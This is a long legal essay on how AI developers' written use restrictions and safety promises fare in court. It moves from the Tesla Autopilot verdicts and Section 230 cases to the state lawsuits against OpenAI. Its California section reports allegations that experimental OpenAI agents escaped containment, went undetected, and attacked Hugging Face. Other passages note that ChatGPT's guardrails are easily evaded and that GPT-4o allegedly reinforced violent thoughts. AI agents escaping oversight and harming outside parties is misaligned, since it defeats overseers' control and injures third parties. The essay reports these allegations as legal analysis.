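Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road at all times. In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla wrote that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" and warned of injury or death. It told drivers not to use Autosteer on city streets or where there might be pedestrians, but they could still switch it on there.

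In April 2023, the jury in the first trial over an Autopilot crash found Tesla not at fault. Justine Hsu had sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract after her 2016 Model S veered into the centre median of a Los Angeles street in 2019, injuring her face. Nayak and Schneider (2023), in *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*, reported that Tesla relied on the manual's instruction not to use Autosteer on city streets and on a notice that appears whenever a driver engages the system.

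Michael Brooks, director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, doubted that the jury had fully examined the issues. He argued that Tesla knew people would use Autopilot on city streets and had the technology to prevent it, but chose to allow "that foreseeable misuse".

Tesla won again in October 2023, in a case over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a California freeway, hit a tree and caught fire. His passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, survived with serious injuries and sought $400 million. As Nayak described in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault* (2023), they argued that a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot steer sharply off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had drunk alcohol, that there was no evidence Autopilot was on, and that only a person could have turned the wheel so far. Tesla's written limits on where to use Autopilot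 mattered little because Lee was driving on a freeway.

Tesla lost for the first time in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The car limited its cruise control to 45 mph away from highways. McGee overrode this limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was badly injured.

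The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm about them. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that he, as the driver, was responsible for stopping at signs. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have enforced its road limit in software. Engineers call the conditions a system is built for its operational design domain, and blocking its use elsewhere is often called geofencing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended such a limit to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, and Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs' experts said that General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on its intended roads. Tesla's car could evidently tell roads apart to some degree, since it applied a lower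 speed limit on this one.

Tesla partly enforced one of its rules. A driver who repeatedly ignored alerts to pay attention received a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use. A banned chatbot user can similarly get around a ban by opening a second account, though McGee's reset was even easier.

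In June 2025 Bloom allowed the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to go to trial. She dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and a negligent-misrepresentation claim because the victims had never relied on Tesla's statements. She held that McGee's admissions did not make him the only legal cause of the crash, since a jury could find that the design had encouraged him to rely too much on the car.

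The warning claim survived even though McGee had never read the manual. Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, and the plaintiffs' expert said it was hard to find there. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee had not read it. She also rejected Tesla's argument that the danger was obvious. She thought reasonable people could disagree about whether drivers knew the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, even though everybody knows that distracted driving is dangerous.

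### From 33% of the fault to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the compensatory damages before that division as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Comparative fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about $86 million, or two-thirds, but did not reduce the punitive award. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

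Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. It argued that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) contains the most developed version of the misuse argument. The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla for omitting geofencing, camera-based driver monitoring and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them,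 and that no car then on sale would have prevented this crash. Braking for objects beside the road might also have made cars stop suddenly and unnecessarily. The Chamber warns that manufacturers will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others.

McGee was extremely careless, and the brief is probably right that some of the proposed features had drawbacks, but its argument about geofencing is less persuasive. Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but even a rare feature can be a reasonable alternative if a competitor has made it work. The Chamber's point about false alarms concerns braking and does not apply to a system that cannot be turned on when the car is on the wrong road.

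Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the $200 million punitive award. The group argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury put most of the fault on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

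The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the *Benavides* appeal as pending in August 2026, and no decision appears to have followed by early December. A reversal would remove the only jury verdict against Tesla among these three cases, so developers should be cautious about treating *Benavides* as settled law.

Tesla has settled other suits. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one settlement in September 2026. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes a settlement that month over the death of Genesis Mendoza, whose Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. According to the report, that ruling led Tesla to settle, but the terms are confidential and the company may have had other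 reasons.

### Why the juries disagreed

| | Hsu | Molander | Benavides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | April 2023, for Tesla | October 2023, for Tesla | August 2025, against Tesla |
| Who sued | The driver | Two passengers | An injured bystander and the estate of another |
| Main claims | Negligence, fraud, breach of contract | Manufacturing defect | Design defect, failure to warn |
| Road | City street | Freeway | Two-lane rural road |
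| Was Autopilot on? | The driver said it was | Disputed | Yes, at least partly |

The simplest explanation for the outcome in *Molander* is the lack of proof that Autopilot was on. If it was off, no argument about its design could have helped the passengers. Their lawyers also argued that the system malfunctioned, whereas the *Benavides* plaintiffs could win even if Autopilot worked as Tesla intended. *Molander* is therefore poor evidence about whether written restrictions protect a developer.

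*Hsu* is the better comparison with *Benavides*. In both cases a driver used Autosteer on a kind of road the manual excluded, but Hsu was suing over her own injuries. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* argues that an innocent victim made a large difference. A driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing in most states. The record supports this explanation for the size of the *Benavides* judgment, but the explanation fits *Hsu* less well. Hsu sued in California, where her own fault would have reduced her damages without eliminating them, and the jury did not find Tesla even partly at fault. Sympathy may have mattered too, though the child in *Molander* lost despite being just as innocent as the couple in Key Largo.

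Marketing probably did more to raise the punitive award than to establish fault. Before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and Tesla had released a video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Bloom cited the company's public statements when she allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, concluded that companies must expect their advertising to be used as evidence at trial. But McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, and nobody showed that he had seen the video. Hsu had also alleged fraud, without success.

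The evidence about an available technical limit has the firmest support in the court record. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* lists the missing road restriction among the two main design theories that Bloom sent to the jury, and WSHB likewise reads the case as one about foreseeable misuse. Bloom also relied on the missing restriction in her ruling on punitive damages, holding that a jury could find reckless disregard for life because Tesla had received the safety board's recommendation and could have followed it but did not. A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Tesla v. Banner* in February 2025, blocking punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash after finding the system "state-of-the-art". Bloom distinguished that case partly because it arose at an earlier stage of the lawsuit, with less evidence.

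This explanation has a gap. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that a road restriction would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. To find that the missing restriction caused the crash, the jury had to accept that McGee would have paid more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. That is plausible, but no one can test it. We also can't tell from the verdict whether jurors cared most about the missing road restriction, the weak monitoring of drivers or the warnings.

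## When a written restriction is used against the developer

The passer-by's lawyers will read the developer's documents as closely as the developer's own lawyers do. If they find a rule the developer ignored, they can argue that it fell short of its own standard of reasonable care, that it took on the job of protecting people and did it badly, or that it misled the public. Courts have limited all of these arguments. The claim of misleading the public is now central to the suits ten states have brought against OpenAI.

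### Breaking one's own rules

Suppose the developer's internal procedures require staff to review every account flagged for bomb-making within 24 hours of the flag, and staff left the bomber's account alone for a week. Breaking the developer's own rule usually isn't an admission of negligence in law, though a juror might take it as one.

Boehm (2002) explained why in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright*, an opinion for the Indiana Supreme Court. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of an Indiana Wal-Mart. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the store's manual, which required employees never to leave a spill unattended and to cordon off the area until the floor was safe. Witnesses disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider violations of the manual, and that such violations tended to show the degree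 of care Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary. The jury assessed Wright's damages at $600,000 and found her 30% at fault, so she was awarded $420,000.

The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of the judge's added sentence. Boehm pointed out that a company's rules may demand more than the company thinks ordinary care requires. A shop, for example, may want spills cleaned up quickly to look tidy or to protect its merchandise. Even if the manual recorded Wal-Mart's opinion of ordinary care, that opinion was irrelevant, because negligence law holds everyone to an objective standard. For the same reason, Boehm added, a careless company cannot defend itself by proving that it believed it was being careful.

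He also thought the rule was good policy because it encourages companies to follow best practices without turning those practices into legal duties. If internal rules set the legal standard, a developer that required itself to finish a review within 24 hours but took 48 would automatically be negligent, while a competitor that had no such rule and never reviewed anything might escape liability. The first developer's lawyers would then advise it to delete its review rule, and the public would be worse off.

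The *Wright* decision only partly removes this incentive, because Wal-Mart never disputed that the jury could see the manual. Most of the authorities Boehm cited treat internal rules as relevant but not conclusive. A Florida appeals court wanted jurors to be expressly cautioned that such rules are not a legal standard. New York's highest court went further and held that breaking a rule that demands more than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence.

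Jurors may find these distinctions hard to apply. During jury selection, Wright's lawyer got a potential juror to agree that ignoring her own employer's handbook would fall below what the company considered reasonable. The decision doesn't stop a lawyer from reading a manual aloud at trial, as Wright's lawyer did, but the judge may not tell jurors that the manual shows what ordinary care is. An Indiana appeals court later applied the same reasoning to a school's medical emergency procedures (Indiana Courts, 2010). The court objected to an instruction that would have let jurors find the school negligent merely because it had not, for instance, assembled a first-aid team.

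Unlike Wal-Mart's manual, a usage policy gives instructions to users, so it is the bomber, not the developer, who breaks the policy by asking for a recipe. A developer's internal review procedures and safety frameworks are closer to the manual. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, including by outside auditors. The state says OpenAI instead tested its GPT-4o model for one week so that it could launch a day before Google released a rival. If the court follows the approach in *Wright*, departing from the framework would not by itself prove negligence, but jurors could consider it.

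*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look at an AI system's safety architecture, rather than the developer's written rules, as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. A developer with working filters would have better evidence of care than one with only a well-written policy, so the proposal would favour genuine restrictions.

### Proving what the developer knew

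Lawyers also use internal documents to show that a company knew about a danger. *Wright* does not prevent this, because the document is used as evidence of what the company knew, not to tell the jury how careful the company should have been. That knowledge is relevant because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on it.

Florida, for example, quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe input with "advice on committing crimes". The state argues from this that OpenAI had known about the problem for years. That argument is reasonable but limited, because the report described a general tendency in an early model. The report is good evidence that OpenAI could foresee criminal misuse, but weaker evidence that it consciously disregarded a particular danger, which is roughly what punitive damages require. The federal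 recommendation that Tesla left unanswered was much more specific.

A usage policy is weaker evidence than a failed test that the developer knew about a risk. The developer may have copied the ban from a standard list, whereas a failed test shows that the model helps with the prohibited use.

A developer that publishes such failures helps future plaintiffs, but it can't protect itself simply by staying ignorant, because negligence also covers dangers it should have known about. Florida accuses OpenAI of ignoring dangers it had found and of not looking hard enough for others.

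### Taking on the job of protecting someone

US law does not generally require people to protect strangers, but someone who starts to do so voluntarily must do it with reasonable care. This is the basis of a negligent-undertaking claim. The usual conditions come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, and section 324A covers injured third parties such as the passer-by. The defendant must have undertaken a service for somebody that it should have recognised as necessary to protect others, and it must have performed that service carelessly. The victim must then show at least one of the following:

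- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim;
- the harm happened because the victim, or the person receiving the service, relied on the undertaking.

Section 323 sets similar conditions for harm to the person receiving the service, who must show increased risk or reliance. In a typical case, a firm agrees to inspect a building's lifts. The owner stops checking them, the firm skips a visit, and a lift falls.

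A published ban on bomb-making fits these conditions poorly, because telling users not to do something is hardly a service. "We monitor for weapons" comes closer, but the Restatement (Second) left open whether a promise is enough if nobody begins to carry it out. Courts usually judge increased risk against what the risk would have been if the defendant had undertaken nothing. If a developer writes a ban and forgets about it, the passer-by is in no more danger than if the developer had written nothing. She also didn't rely on the ban, since she had never read it and gave up no other protection because of it.

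A school would have a better claim if it cancelled its own monitoring software because a developer had promised to alert it to threats. A user might too, if the product itself had promised to help them. Florida repeats an allegation from the family of Joshua Enneking, who killed himself in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans for suicide, and then did not. If that is true, ChatGPT promised a protective service to an identifiable person who needed it. His family would still have to prove that the promise made a difference, perhaps by showing that he was waiting for the promised help.

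In its negligence claim, Florida says OpenAI assumed its duties "voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege of selling and distributing ChatGPT", but does not identify a protective task that anyone relied on. The claim looks more like ordinary negligence than a negligent undertaking.

Online platforms have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post. Siler (2024), in *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc*, retells the most relevant earlier case, *Barnes v. Yahoo*. A woman's estranged boyfriend had put nude pictures of her on a fake Yahoo profile. A Yahoo director promised her by telephone to have the profile taken down, but it stayed up. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Section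 230 barred her negligent-undertaking claim because removing posts is a publisher's work, but it allowed her to sue over the broken promise. The court reasoned that a company can promise to remove something without removing it, so the promise creates a separate duty.

The protection covers only information that someone else provides. A developer whose model writes the bomb recipe itself will find the protection harder to claim than Yahoo did.

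### The app that promised to unmask bullies

The Ninth Circuit applied *Barnes* to a written rule in August 2024. Yolo Technologies made a Snapchat extension, marketed mainly to teenagers, that let people ask their followers questions and get anonymous answers. Yolo told new users that it would ban people for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. According to the plaintiffs, it had at most ten employees for ten million users and never carried out either threat.

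One girl, whom the court called A.K., received death threats and asked Yolo to unmask the senders, but got no response. Carson Bride, another young user, received a stream of humiliating messages and searched online for a way to identify the senders. He killed himself in June 2020. When his mother wrote to Yolo's address for law enforcement, the message bounced.

She sued with three other young users. The trial court dismissed the whole case under Section 230, and they appealed. Siler, writing for the Ninth Circuit, asked whether the duty behind each claim came from Yolo's role as a publisher or from something else, such as a promise, and whether Yolo could fulfil that duty only by moderating content. The product-liability claims failed because they were based on the idea that anonymity is inherently dangerous, and the danger consisted of other people's messages. But the misrepresentation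 claims could go ahead because they rested on what Yolo had told its users, and Section 230, Siler wrote, "does not immunize them from breaking their promises".

He also denied that the ruling would "make all violations of their own terms of service into actionable claims". The court had decided only that Section 230 did not block the misrepresentation claims, and the plaintiffs still had to prove them.

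Goldman (2026) reports in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* that Yolo stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted, leaving the plaintiffs unopposed. The trial judge still refused to rule for them in March 2026 and dismissed the case on 11 May. He found terms such as "inappropriate usage" and "harassing messages" too subjective for a court to call the statements false. He also did not think Yolo had promised the victims anything, because it had addressed its threats ("you'll be banned") to bullies. Finally, he did not find it plausible that the plaintiffs were justified in relying on Yolo's statements.

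Goldman has long criticized the 2024 ruling and argues that Yolo never made an enforceable promise. He expected the plaintiffs to appeal. The Ninth Circuit's position is unclear. In another case, it rejected a claim based on the dating app Grindr's statement that it offered a "safe and secure environment for its users", treating the statement as a description of the app's moderation policy. In *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, Goldman (2025) wrote that he did not know exactly where the court's law stood.

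The dismissal matters to AI developers because most use restrictions are written like Yolo's threats. They tell the user what not to do and what may happen if the user does it. Under the trial judge's reasoning, the bomber's victim could not treat a sentence addressed to the bomber as a promise to her. A developer takes a greater risk when it tells the people who want protection something specific that a court can verify, for example that it will alert parents within an hour if their child discusses suicide.

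Lawsuits can also affect enforcement before any court rules on the promise. Snap, which runs Snapchat, suspended Yolo's access 48 hours after the plaintiffs sued and later banned anonymous messaging apps from its app store. The timing suggests the suit prompted the suspension, though Snap may have had other reasons.

### Florida

State attorneys general avoid one of the difficulties that defeated Yolo's users. Under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to find particular users who read and relied on the statement. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation, and it could be enormous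 if each of ChatGPT's millions of Florida users counted separately.

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General relies mainly on OpenAI's marketing. OpenAI had posted that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission. The state says OpenAI also misrepresented how thoroughly it tested its models.

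The state contrasts these statements with Adam Raine's death, the Florida State University shooting and several other killings and suicides in which people had used ChatGPT. It alleges that the free version has no age check and that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to the child's, and then only in "limited situations". It also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning, then provided detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. None of this has been tested at trial, and much of it comes from press reports and other plaintiffs' complaints.

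Four of the ten counts rest on the consumer-protection statute. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

Some of the quoted promises would be easier for a court to judge than others. Calling safety "core to our mission" is probably too vague to be false. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is aimed at parents, unlike Yolo's threats to bullies, but "helps" commits OpenAI to little. The most precise promise in the complaint is a pledge to give 20% of the company's computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI. The state alleges that the team got only 1% or 2%, mostly on the oldest hardware. A court could settle that with records, but OpenAI could reasonably question whether many people chose its chatbot because of the company's research budget.

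OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In the private suits over the university shooting, the company has argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product at all (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Those arguments could help against Florida's design-defect and failure-to-warn counts, but they would do little against the deception counts, since a company can also mislead people about a service.

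On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier widened his investigation of the company to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The court appears not to have ruled on the injunction by early December.

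### Eight more states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Each state filed in its own courts, but they share outside lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The states also say OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

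The states allege harms similar to those Florida alleged: encouraging violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through measures such as its app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and that users can easily get around some of its guardrails. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. In addition to the deception claims, Montana and some of the other states invoke state privacy law. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

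A filter that is easy to evade may still be a genuine restriction rather than a defensive one if it stops many casual users. It does not have to be perfect, but it becomes a problem in a deception case when the company advertises it as stronger than it is.

OpenAI will probably respond that its statements were too general to mislead anyone and that it did adopt safeguards. The eight cases are still at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether the claims can proceed. Counting Florida's case, courts in nine states face much the same questions and may well answer them differently.

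### California and the promises about testing

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is over OpenAI's own experiments, in which no user had broken a rule, while the other states are concerned mainly with what ChatGPT does for its users. The promises at issue in California concern how the company monitored and contained its models while testing them, so they are not use restrictions.

According to the Attorney General of California, OpenAI told the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to stop a model from breaking out. The state alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging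 Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California sued under section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out, which may be a fair complaint about the state's priorities but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI promised constant oversight and failed to provide it. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had tested the allegations.

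If California proves its account, the promises about oversight will be stronger evidence of deception than most of the marketing that Florida quotes, because a court can compare a promise of "constant oversight" with monitoring records.

### Keeping the promise or writing a vaguer one

A developer worried about such suits can make its statements true or say less. The Yolo dismissal makes saying less look attractive, since the plaintiffs lost partly because Yolo's rules were vague. "We take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove than "we review every flagged account within 24 hours", and it doesn't require the developer to do anything specific.

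But vagueness protects a company only against claims based on its statements. Florida's counts for unfair practices, negligence and defective design would remain even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. A vague policy is also less useful in the developer's defense, because it is harder to argue that a user broke an unclear rule. Parents, schools and businesses may prefer a competitor that makes clear commitments. Laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also rule out complete silence for those companies.

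A better way to be cautious is to make a narrow claim and keep it. "We compare uploaded images with a database of known abuse material" is a smaller promise than "we do not tolerate abuse", but it is more informative and the company can prove it. A developer could also state that it monitors for biological weapons but not for home-made guns. This disclosure would be embarrassing and might help somebody looking for a weak spot, so some vagueness about safeguards has a legitimate security purpose. But the disclosure would stop the public from assuming that the company enforces every ban equally.

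Nobody has documented a developer softening a use restriction in response to deception suits. OpenAI dropped its military ban well before the state suits, reportedly for commercial reasons. Florida's lawyers noticed a smaller edit in ChatGPT's settings, where OpenAI used to say that the memory feature made the chatbot "more helpful as you chat" and now says that it makes responses more relevant and personalised. But that text describes a product feature rather than restricting use, and OpenAI's help pages still call the remembered information helpful. OpenAI has also become less open about enforcement, but there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Anthropic's 2025 revision made its rules more specific.

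These examples are too few to show which response is more common. The suits are recent, and a lawyer's advice to tone down a draft would normally stay confidential. The legal incentives are easier to work out. A bare ban that promises no enforcement creates little risk of a deception claim, so these suits give a developer little reason to enforce it. They put pressure mainly on developers that advertise their safeguards. Such a developer can build what it advertised or change the advertisement, and changing the advertisement costs less. Building the safeguards also creates a legal risk, because once staff start reviewing dangerous conversations, as OpenAI's did before the Tumbler Ridge massacre, the company may be held liable for not reporting what they saw.

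## What a developer becomes responsible for by enforcing its rules

Suppose the developer enforces its weapons ban. On Monday its classifier flags the bomber's messages, on Tuesday an employee reads them and closes his account, and on Friday the bomb goes off. The passer-by's lawyers now have a dated record showing that an employee read about the plan and told no one. If the developer had never looked, it could have argued that it knew nothing about him.

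What a developer learns by enforcing its rules can hurt it in court in two ways. The knowledge may persuade a court that the developer owed the victim a duty of care. If a duty already exists, the knowledge helps to prove breach. Under Hand's formula, the chance that a random user will bomb somebody is minute, but it is much higher for a man whose plans an employee has just read, and the burden of calling the police is small. Online services faced a version of this problem in the 1990s.

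### CompuServe and Prodigy

In US defamation law, a newspaper is generally responsible for a letter it prints much as if it had written the letter. A bookshop is responsible for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book said.

CompuServe, an early online service, carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about the broadcasting business. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue without CompuServe reviewing it first. A competitor sued over remarks it considered defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe like a bookshop. The competitor had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the remarks, so CompuServe won without a trial.

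Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It published content guidelines, used software to screen messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its Money Talk board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued. Prodigy protested that users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial judge treated it like a newspaper. By choosing to control what appeared, he wrote, Prodigy had "opened it up to a greater liability than CompuServe". (Stratton's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

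After these two rulings, a service was safer if it left its message boards alone than if it moderated them imperfectly.

### How Section 230 removed the penalty

Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*, according to the official report on the final bill. The law protects services from being treated as the publisher of users' posts, whether or not they moderate. It separately protects good-faith decisions to remove or restrict objectionable material.

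In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service from liability for a user's post even after the service has received complaints about it. The judges reasoned that if notice created liability, a service that investigated its users' posts would discover more potentially defamatory ones and so face more lawsuits. An AI developer that monitors its users faces the same problem.

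Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's developer, because the law's first protection covers only information provided by somebody else. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and the developer's model wrote the answer. A developer can argue that the model only recombines other people's material at the user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. The counterargument is that a search engine points to an existing page, whereas a model may compose instructions that nobody had written before. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated text might fall outside the law's protection, and the law's two sponsors in Congress have said it does. They probably have the better argument, at least for a long and specific answer, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

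Even if Section 230 covered everything a model writes, it might not cover a developer's failure to warn someone of a danger. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a modelling website whose owner allegedly knew that two men were using it to find women to drug and rape. One victim sued the owner for failing to warn her. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the owner could have warned her without removing any posts. It did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her. Because the owner had learned about the men from an outside source, the court also did not have to consider a company that learns of a danger through its own moderation. OpenAI is such a company in the Tumbler Ridge suits, which are in a federal court within the Ninth Circuit.

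### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police, because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

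Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

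Accounts of the internal decision include claims that are not in O'Leary's letter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it to the police, but the company's leaders overruled them. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar allegation in the first group of US lawsuits, and MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) summarises a later group. The table compares these allegations with OpenAI's statements in O'Leary's letter and in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

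| | What OpenAI says | What plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| First account | It flagged, reviewed and banned the account | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Police | The conversations did not meet its threshold | The safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and they refused |
| Motive | It has to weigh safety against users' privacy | Executives put the company's image ahead of public safety |
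| Second account | Its detection system missed it | The company failed to act while she continued her conversations |
| ChatGPT's answers | It trains its models to refuse help that could enable violence | The GPT-4o model reinforced and elaborated violent thoughts |

The alleged debate matters most for punitive damages. If emails show that specialists thought an attack was likely and managers refused to report it for publicity reasons, a jury could find conscious disregard of a known danger. If the reviewers simply disagreed about a borderline case, that is much weaker evidence. Companies would be foolish to treat every internal objection as an admission of fault, because they would soon stop asking for objections.

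The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, which helps OpenAI's claim that it saw no imminent plan in June. The delay also makes causation harder to prove, because the plaintiffs must show that a report in June would have led the police to do something that still mattered in February. The second account may therefore be the more serious problem for OpenAI, because the conversations on it continued closer to the shooting and the company's enforcement system was supposed to find it.

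### The apology and the lawsuits

Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) published a letter from Sam Altman in April. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account", but did not say that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert anyone. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents the province's courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, but the federal rules of evidence used in the US suits have no equivalent.

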